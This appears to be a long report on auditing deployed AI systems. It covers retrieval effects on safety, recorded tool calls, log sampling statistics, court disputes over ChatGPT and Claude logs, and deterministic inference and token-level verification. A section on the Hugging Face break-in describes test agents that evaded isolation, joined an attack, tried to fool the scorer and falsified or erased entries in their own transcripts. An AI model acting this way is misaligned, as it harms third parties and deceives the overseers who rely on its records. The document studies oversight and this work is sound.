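Retrieval can also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make a model less safe, even when the model and the documents were each safe on their own. Some existing methods of provoking unsafe answers also worked less well on systems with retrieval, so an inspector who uses only those methods could get a falsely reassuring result.

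Researchers disagree somewhat about the reason. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to the presence of retrieved text, rather than to its accuracy or the number of documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the documents themselves. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same subject that did not, and with random harmless articles. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered accurately, so lower figures are generally safer.

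| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

An accurate answer is not always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automatic judges rate how unsafe the answers were. Every model was least safe when the documents included the answer. Articles on the same subject made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi slightly less safe, but not the other three. All five models were safer with random articles than with none, which is evidence against the idea that retrieved text is harmful in itself. The models may have relied on the articles, which did not contain an answer.

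Qwen was safer than Gemma and Ministral without documents, but it was the least safe of the five models when the documents contained the answer. Testing the models alone would have put these products in the wrong order, so an inspector worried about dangerous advice also needs the corpus. The study covers only fairly small open models because its questions would have broken the terms of commercial services.

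### Live search, outside tools and memory

The city can copy its own web pages but not the rest of the web. A search company decides which pages its index covers and how to rank them, and may not disclose either. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which used the commercial search service Tavily, concludes that nobody can repeat a complete run exactly. Websites also change their content and block automated visitors, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out. An outside tool, such as another company's booking system, presents the same difficulty, and using it again may have real consequences.

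The most direct substitute for a live search service is a recording of its results. For each search, *VistaHop* (2026) stores the provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address, title and summary of every result. This shows an inspector what the agent received. A recording can also replace the service when the agent runs again, but only if the agent makes the same request. *SciHazard* (2026) files each result under the exact query, settings and date limit, so if a new query differs by even one word, the software has to send it to the live service.

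Agents change their wording often enough for this to be a serious limitation. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, recorded calls to real tools, covering 993 tools in all, and then ran agents on the recordings instead. The agents made 124,765 calls:

- 33.1 per cent matched a recorded call exactly;
- 18.4 per cent had the same meaning as a recorded call, in the judgement of a language model, and got its result;
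- 13.8 per cent got a new response that a language model wrote from similar recordings;
- 34.7 per cent got an error.

An inspector should be wary of the written responses, since an agent could act on output that no real tool returned. The errors are less misleading, but they may send the agent in a direction it would not otherwise have taken. Lu and colleagues also excluded any tool that requires a login or retains state from earlier calls, which would have ruled out the city's case system.

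Recordings are better for checking what an agent did than for finding out what it would have done with different information. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, can rerun a saved command with the saved tool results. It also has an experimental mode for testing changes, but a change to a tool result does not reach the agent as it runs, so an inspector could not use this mode to find out how the agent would have answered if a search had returned a corrected page.

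A dated snapshot of the web lets the agent try new searches. Cole and colleagues gave their engineering agents a snapshot from 1 October 2026, so that agents tested in different months could read the same pages. The snapshot does not reproduce a live search engine's ranking, so the agent may find a different page first. It must also date from close to the period under inspection, because an inspector could learn little from an October snapshot about what a search returned in March.

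The remaining substitute is a simulated service, which lets an agent send messages, change records and make mistakes without affecting anybody, but is hard to make realistic. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked its simulation of Lark, a workplace app, against 50 records of real use, half of them failures. Before each comparison, the researchers had to recreate the users and other data that existed at the time, since a missing user alone could make the simulator fail. A cruder simulator used for comparison returned generic error messages, so an agent that normally reads the specific error and corrects its request would do worse there than in real use.

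Even a good simulation can be in the wrong state without anybody noticing. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded actions from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each action, 68 matched. Most of the original mismatches were trivial differences in the text about login expiry times, but in four cases the data stored in the simulated phone also differed.

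In another case, two reconstructions of the same run matched the original in every respect that Liu and Lu had checked. When the researchers then made the same password-reset request in both, the replies were identical, but the simulator stored different data in each because their random-number generators had been in different positions. This difference could matter to an inspector who wants to change a step and let the agent continue, though it would not matter to one who only wants to know what the agent had done before the request.

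User memory is easy for the company to copy but difficult to sample, because it belongs to one person and can change after every conversation. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a design that stores facts from earlier exchanges, finds the ones closest to the new question and drops any that a later fact has replaced. In its tests, only the order in which facts arrived showed which was current, so a copy would have to preserve that order too.

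If the contractor had added such a memory to the benefits chatbot and kept old versions of it, the inspector could ask for the claimant's memory as it stood on 3 March. Without old versions, the inspector could build up a similar memory by holding scripted conversations from a test account. This could show that the memory can change an answer about deadlines, but not that it changed the answer the claimant received.

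## Logs of what the system did

Only logs show what the benefits chatbot actually told claimants, since a test conversation shows only what it might tell them. Logs contain real people's questions, including ones no inspector would think to ask, and answers from the complete product, with its filters, routing and documents in place. However, a log cannot show how the chatbot would have answered if it had been given the correct page.

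### What a useful entry contains

The contractor's entry proves that the claimant got the wrong deadline but doesn't show why, because it lists only the titles of the retrieved pages.

To trace the cause, the inspector needs the model's complete input, the exact model version, the scaffold's release, the sampling settings, and every tool call with its result. If a filter changed or blocked a draft answer, the inspector also needs the draft. Each step needs a timestamp and an identifier that lets the inspector match it with other companies' records.

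Real logs often lack some of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave outside investigators transcripts of what each agent had done. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

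A log can also be complete but hard to use. The New York Times and several other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and part of the case depends on ChatGPT's logs. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it compresses older conversations for storage and can search only a few details about each one, such as the date, until it decompresses them. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain that OpenAI also has no document "detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs". An inspector should ask for such a document along with the logs, or for an engineer who can explain them.

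### How many records an inspector needs

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of its conversations, and an inspector examines n conversations chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so the probability that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer, the inspector needs about 3/p records, where p is the share of conversations in which the chatbot gives one. This is because the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, the inspector needs about 300,000 records. With 100,000, the chance of finding one is only 63 per cent.

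The rule also works in reverse. An inspector who examines 300,000 random records and finds no dangerous answers can be 95 per cent confident that their rate is below about 1 in 100,000. A service with 10 million conversations a day could still give nearly 100 dangerous answers daily.

Reading 300,000 conversations at one a minute would take 5,000 hours, so inspectors will usually have software pick out the suspicious ones. If the software recognises only 60 per cent of dangerous answers, the inspector needs 3/(0.6p) records, or 500,000 in this example. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. An inspector learns little more from twenty failures than from one if they all come from the same user repeating a question, so it is usually better to sample whole conversations, or even users, than single messages.

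Measuring how often something happens takes many more records than finding one example. In another copyright case, music publishers led by Concord are suing Anthropic, partly over song lyrics in Claude's answers. For the purpose of choosing a sample, both sides accepted that 0.006 per cent of records might be relevant. By the 3/p rule, 50,000 random records would probably include at least one. To estimate the rate, they needed a different calculation, known as Cochran's formula:

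n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

Z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and E is the margin of error as a share of the rate. With a margin of 25 per cent, an estimate of 60 relevant records per million could be wrong by 15 in either direction. The two sides argued over the margin in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set a figure between theirs.

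| Proposal | Records | Relevant records expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | 60 | 25% |
| The court | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% |
| Music publishers | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% |

The margin depends almost entirely on the number of relevant records, and is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. Anthropic was right that the size of the whole collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The publishers argued more convincingly that some of the requests they cared about were much rarer than 0.006 per cent. A sample large enough to measure the common requests might include hardly any of the rarer ones.

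### When somebody selects the records

All these calculations assume that every record had the same chance of selection. Suppose the city's chatbot has had a million conversations, and in ten of them it wrongly told a claimant that she had no right to appeal. The true rate is 1 in 100,000. The inspector searches for the word "appeal" and gets 50,000 conversations, which include six of the ten. The search misses the other four because those claimants wrote things like "can I fight this?"

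Six in 50,000, or about 1 in 8,000, is far too high. Six in a million is too low, because it leaves out the four that the search missed. The inspector could look for these in a random sample of the remaining 950,000 conversations, but would have to read a little over half of that remainder for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the four. A keyword search is still the best way to find other claimants who got the same wrong answer, some of whom may have time to appeal.

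Selection by the company is worse, because the inspector may not know how it worked. If dangerous conversations are a tenth as likely as others to enter a sample of 300,000, the chance of seeing at least one falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. Even an honest company may delete conversations when users ask it to, and users may be quickest to delete the ones that embarrass them. A random sample of the remaining conversations would then make the chatbot look safer than it is, and the inspector couldn't tell this from the sample.

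Having the inspector select the records is a sensible precaution. The company supplies a list of record numbers and dates, the inspector picks from it at random, and the company delivers those records. The inspector can then count how many are missing and ask why. This doesn't help with records that the company deleted before it made the list.

*Stratified sampling* lets the inspector concentrate on one kind of record without spoiling the arithmetic. The inspector divides the records into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each. The overall rate is then

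p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

where each W is a group's share of all the records and each p is the failure rate found in that group. Suppose 10,000 of the city's million conversations are about appeals. A simple random sample of 10,000 would include only about 100 of them, so the inspector instead takes 5,000 conversations about appeals and 5,000 about everything else. The chatbot gave a wrong deadline in 200 of the first group and 5 of the second, which is 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The overall rate is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.14 per cent. Simply counting 205 errors in 10,000 conversations would give 2.05 per cent, nearly 15 times too high. Keywords can safely define the groups here, because the inspector also samples the conversations that don't contain them.

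The judge in the Anthropic case ordered a stratified sample of 5 million records, half from the 27 days before the publishers sued and half from the following 156 days. This allows a comparison of Claude before and after the lawsuit, but calculating a single rate requires weighting the two periods by their traffic. Anthropic had wanted every record to have an equal chance of selection. It warned that hand-picked periods could contain too many weekends, or the weeks when the publishers' own investigators were entering requests. Random selection within fixed periods removes some of these problems, but the periods could still include the investigators' requests.

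### The records of the Hugging Face break-in

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was an inspection based almost entirely on logs of OpenAI's internal tests, not of customer traffic. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Many of its tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

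For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how the attack worked but is a poor guide to how readily agents joined, because an agent that heard about the attack and stayed out might leave no such signs.

For the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators could now compare agents that joined the attack with agents that did not. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part. The investigators still could not tell how many of the tens of thousands of agents had misbehaved, because even the wider set left out nearly all those that never found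 the board.

The investigators also had a copy of the board, which let them check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could read only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

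This method is good and takes little work because it uses one record to test another. But 100 messages is a small sample. Even if the investigators had traced every one, up to about 3 per cent of messages could still have come from agents outside the set under the 3/p rule. The check also cannot detect agents that never posted on the board. Some agents passed files to each other through outside services, although Wijk and colleagues think this was a small part of the total.

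Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have removed that doubt, but OpenAI might not have let the transcripts leave its control.

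About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the other model, which the investigators could not query. It was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Wijk and colleagues think that agents cheated because their tasks were impossible, and the agents' written reasoning supports this. To test it directly, the investigators would have needed to give the same model tasks it could solve and see whether it still cheated, which they could not do with transcripts alone, however many OpenAI supplied.

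### Records that the agents falsified

Agents had deliberately falsified entries about their own actions in over 7 per cent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they note that subtler ones would have been harder to notice. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, with the stated aim of deceiving the automatic scorer rather than human investigators.

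Some agents also tried to erase what they had done earlier. The investigators saw no case where this worked, though they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI told them it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they found no sign that anything had been removed.

Inspectors of ordinary products worry that the company might alter its records, but here the product itself altered them. This makes a common safeguard less useful, in which the company sends the regulator a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each day's log. Any later change to the log would produce a different hash, so the regulator can detect deletion and rewriting, but not entries that were false when the system wrote them.

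To catch a false entry, the inspector needs a second record from a machine that the agent could not control. Sometimes the victim has one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face published an account of the attack in July, with evidence from its own systems. In the benefits case, if the chatbot could open claimants' files, the inspector could compare the contractor's log with the city's record of which files the chatbot had opened. If the two disagreed, at least one would be wrong.

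### The terms of the investigation

The seven agreed questions included which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of message boards during training, which had begun in May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

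OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. A private version included over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits.

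These terms gave OpenAI, the company under investigation, a great deal of control. Forlini notes the narrow dates and how much OpenAI has still not disclosed. For example, OpenAI's own report on the incident leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. In that report, OpenAI concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI should have noticed those signs, which is probably the most important question for a regulator.

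METR's defence is partly practical. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, so readers would at least know about any serious disagreement. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they complained about gaps. METR depends on companies' cooperation and does not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues admit that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

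This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary investigation. The report is not flattering to OpenAI, and without the agreement there might have been no outside investigation. It is a much weaker reason for a regulator to accept similar terms, because a regulator with legal powers does not need the company to invite it back.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented sample of customer logs comes from The New York Times's case against OpenAI, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations from which it had removed identifying details. The publishers want the logs partly to show how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users.

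The publishers and OpenAI bargained over the sample size. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had relied on how the court in the Anthropic case used Cochran's formula. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant, so the same formula can be used to estimate what each side stood to gain or lose.

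| Sample | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 1.7% to 0.7% |

Twenty million conversations seem ample for estimating a single overall rate. The publishers had a better case for more if they wanted to follow changes over time. The sample covers two years, or about 830,000 conversations a month if they are evenly spread. At the lower estimate, only about eight of those would be relevant, too few to show whether a new filter had made a difference.

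The publishers picked the conversations from a list that OpenAI supplied. The list gave details such as dates but not the text, so neither side could easily favour conversations that helped its case. But the publishers could choose only from this list. The sample contained no business customers' conversations, according to *OpenAI slams court order*, and it could not include anything OpenAI had already deleted.

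#### The privacy objections

OpenAI did not want to hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. It offered to search them for the publishers' material and produce only the matches, because the publishers themselves estimated that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. People who were not involved in the lawsuit use ChatGPT to write love letters, manage their money and ask about their immigration status. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the order to letting someone who sues Google read tens of millions of people's Gmail messages.

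Removing names from logs does not fully protect privacy. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone, such as a reporter's work on an unpublished story. The critical commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can often trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. This risk seems particularly high for long conversations, where someone may mention a job, a town and an illness without giving a name.

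Judge Wang found these protections sufficient, together with the court's existing order restricting what the parties could do with evidence. According to the National Law Review, she also considered a third safeguard, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. She pointed out that the court in the Anthropic case had ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce its sample, so that court never had to decide whether to force it to.

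District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Judge Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

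An inspector could expose fewer people by asking the company for everything its search found, plus 3 million of the remaining conversations, chosen at random. This compromise would have kept nearly 17 million conversations private. The random conversations are needed because an answer can copy an article without naming the newspaper, so the search could miss it. If none of the 3 million contained a copied article, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that the search had missed fewer than about one conversation in a million, or 20 in the whole sample. If some did, the inspector would have good grounds for asking for the rest.

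#### Redactions and missing records

Removing private details can remove evidence. Before OpenAI produced the conversations in December 2025, it used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, an average of nearly 1,000 per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the parties' deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to find their articles. An inspector should test the redaction process on a few hundred records before the company applies it to millions.

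The publishers also claim that OpenAI altered the sample. In May 2025, Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, even when users asked for deletion. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs and had to replace over a million of the conversations they had picked. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers put the total at about 10 per cent of the sample, although their figures add up to nearer 9 per cent.

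Losing 9 per cent of the conversations at random would hardly matter, because it would make the sample slightly smaller without changing the rate. But the publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, which are the most likely to contain recent news. If so, the sample understates how often ChatGPT uses their articles, and nobody can correct the estimate without knowing what the missing conversations contained.

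An inspector can sometimes measure the effect of deletion. A protocol in a related case, *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, provides for keyword searches of a test sample and a control sample, each of 5 million rows, to settle a dispute over OpenAI's deletions. An inspector could compare conversations that users deleted with ones they kept. The inspector would have to do this quickly, because OpenAI told the court that it keeps deleted material for only 30 days.

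In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI added a filter against repeating protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These logs should be better evidence of what ChatGPT did without the filter. OpenAI had objected that the largest set, of 78 million conversations, was incomplete and unrepresentative. If that is right, the 88 million logs could give a worse estimate of the overall rate than 300,000 random ones.

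In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all and accused it of hiding that it could search its logs all along. OpenAI replied that they were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The publishers still want to use the sample themselves, but only as a source of examples, not as a representative set. That distinction is statistically sound, because a single genuine log can prove that ChatGPT copied an article even if the sample can't show how often this happens.

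## Reproducing a recorded answer

A genuine log entry proves that the claimant got the wrong deadline, but the inspector may also want to see the chatbot give that answer again. Suppose the city, the contractor and the model company hand over every part of the system as it stood on 3 March. The inspector enters the claimant's question, and the chatbot answers "one month". The same system can give different answers to the same input, so this doesn't show that the log is false or that a part is missing.

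### Why the same input gives different text

The same prompt can produce different answers, partly because serving software usually draws each token at random, deliberately. A random-number generator makes the draws, and its starting value, the *seed*, determines every number it produces. An inspector who has the seed can repeat the draws.

Software can avoid this randomness by always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, but the answers can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

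These differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. Rounded addition, unlike exact addition, is not *associative*, which means that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

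A language model's scores come from long sums, which GPUs, the chips that run most large models, divide among many small processors. How they divide a sum depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server is handling together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When the batch holds one request, two processors each add a pair, giving (a + b) + (c + d). When it holds four requests, each processor has enough work without splitting a sum, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in order. The number of people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the claimant's scores and, occasionally, which token scores highest.

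*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the size of a batch could change a request's results, but the text of the other requests in the batch never did. An inspector can therefore repeat the calculation without seeing other claimants' questions.

One changed token often changes the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for the first hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs diverged almost immediately.

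### Three standards of reproduction

The strictest standard is *identical text*. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls for a similar standard for making AI models, based on reproducible builds in free software, where anyone who starts from the same declared inputs must get a program that is identical down to the last bit. An inspector needs identical text, or something close to it, to check whether the declared model and settings produced a particular log entry.

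A weaker standard is the *same distribution* of answers, meaning that over many runs the sample gives each kind of answer about as often as the service did. The inspector needs this to estimate how many other claimants got the wrong deadline. A sample that always gives the same answer can mislead here. With greedy decoding, for example, it could give the right deadline every time even if the service told three in ten claimants the wrong one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly against deterministic AI, on the grounds that it hides a model's range of answers.

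For many inspections, reproducing the *same finding* is enough. Suppose a chatbot answers the claimant's question wrongly 30 per cent of the time, and two inspectors each ask it that question 200 times. Each will usually count between 47 and 73 wrong answers. Their texts and totals will differ, but both will find that the chatbot often gives the wrong deadline. This standard is also enough to decide whether the outdated page caused the error.

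Rounding can still change a finding if the result is close to a limit. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that changing only a server's load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The effect can be larger on hard problems that need long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated this variation. If a city has promised 99 per cent accuracy, an inspector should hesitate to pass or fail its chatbot on a single score of 99.1 or 98.9.

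The marking of the answers should be exactly repeatable, even if the answers are not. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), an experiment on programs written by a language model, the analysis of the saved results was byte-for-byte identical in all 640 pairs of repeated runs, but nobody could regenerate the model's individual responses. If an inspector keeps every answer, the company has a fair chance to check the marking.

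### Making the service repeat itself

The most direct way to get identical text is *batch-invariant* computation, in which the GPU adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It is slower because the GPU can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

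Gond and colleagues measured how much repeatable answers slow down SGLang, a widely used serving program. Its deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second on large sets of requests. A single request that needed a repeatable answer could also slow down the others. With 11 requests running together, the server produced 931 tokens per second, but 415 if one of them needed a repeatable answer.

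Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 in the same situation. It generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a recalculated token differs from the original, LLM-42 keeps everything before it, uses the recalculated token and generates the rest again. It runs this check only on requests for a repeatable answer.

That is convenient for a planned test but less so for a complaint, because nobody knew on 3 March that the claimant's conversation would matter. The city would have had to request repeatable answers for every conversation. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 was usually still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode when every request needed checking. But in Zhao and colleagues' own test, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant computation. It also discarded 45 per cent of its tokens on one Qwen model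 that sends each token through only some of its parts. A tiny rounding difference may send a token through different parts, which would make the results diverge further.

CoRun, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed instead. It processes each input separately, then generates answers in batches of 256, filling any empty slots with dummy requests. A generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant computation. CoRun processed 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than the batch-invariant version. But when few people are using the service, most of the computation goes to dummy requests, so CoRun suits large batches of test questions better than a public chatbot with little traffic.

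Loss of speed is becoming a weaker reason not to offer repeatable answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant computation built into the model's software and reports minimal overhead. Detent, from November 2026, keeps many of the fast calculation methods but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. With Detent, Xin and colleagues measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

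Cankaya's approach leaves the service unchanged and records the batch size at every step, about one whole number per token. Repeated calculations matched exactly when they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs. Some models with compressed weights were exceptions because their software added numbers in whatever order the processors finished. Cankaya also reproduced the GPU results of a small Qwen model on an ordinary processor, so an inspector may not always need the same hardware.

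Without such emulation, the type of chip matters. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chip, but small differences in the scores between the H100 and the older A100. CoRun's guarantee likewise covers only one combination of hardware and software. A city that rents its model has little control over either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which used commercial models through a hosting service, notes that the service accepted seeds but that they did not make the output repeatable token by token.

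### Checking an answer token by token

An inspector can often check a recorded answer without regenerating it exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents Token-DiFR, a method that measures how far each recorded token is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

1. The service writes the answer using a recorded seed. For every possible token i, the seed produces a random number g_i. The software picks the token with the highest value of z_i + T × g_i, where z_i is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the software pick each token as often as its probability requires. This is *Gumbel-Max sampling*.
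2. The inspector puts the recorded input and the recorded answer into the trusted copy together. The copy calculates the scores at every position, always following the recorded tokens, so an early difference cannot throw off the rest.
3. The inspector uses the seed to produce the same random numbers and finds the token v that the trusted copy would have picked. If the recorded token is c, its Token-DiFR score is

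   d = (z_v + T × g_v) − (z_c + T × g_c)

4. The inspector caps very large values of d, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

If the two tokens match, d is zero. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model's scores are 0.85 for "one" and 0 for "two" (probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3). The seed adds 0.20 to "one" and 1.06 to "two". The totals are 1.05 and 1.06, so the chatbot writes "two". On the inspector's machine, rounding raises the score for "one" to 0.87 and its total to 1.07, so the trusted copy picks "one". Rounding easily explains this mismatch, because d is only 0.01. If the seed had added only 0.10 to "two" and the log still showed "two", d would be 0.97. The inspector would then suspect a different prompt, model or seed, or an altered log.

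To set the threshold, the inspector runs the declared model on hardware and software that everyone accepts, scores its answers the same way, and sees how high the scores go. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It measures the distance from an ideal calculation that has no rounding, because even runs of the declared model differ from one another.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models and report that over 98 per cent of tokens matched. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the hardest to check, and its match rate was lower in some acceptable set-ups. The average scores below exclude the few tokens that the sampling settings would have ruled out.

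| How the service ran Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens matching | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software as the inspector | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |
| Same GPU type, work split between four GPUs | 98% | 0.00 |
| Older GPU type | 97% | 0.02 |
| Different serving software | 95% | 0.06 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 |

Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect detection. When the researchers considered only thresholds with false alarm rates below 1 per cent, the AUROC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1 at 1,000. Smaller changes were harder to detect. Even with 10,000 tokens, the standard version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on this model, though a version that gives more weight to rare large differences may do better.

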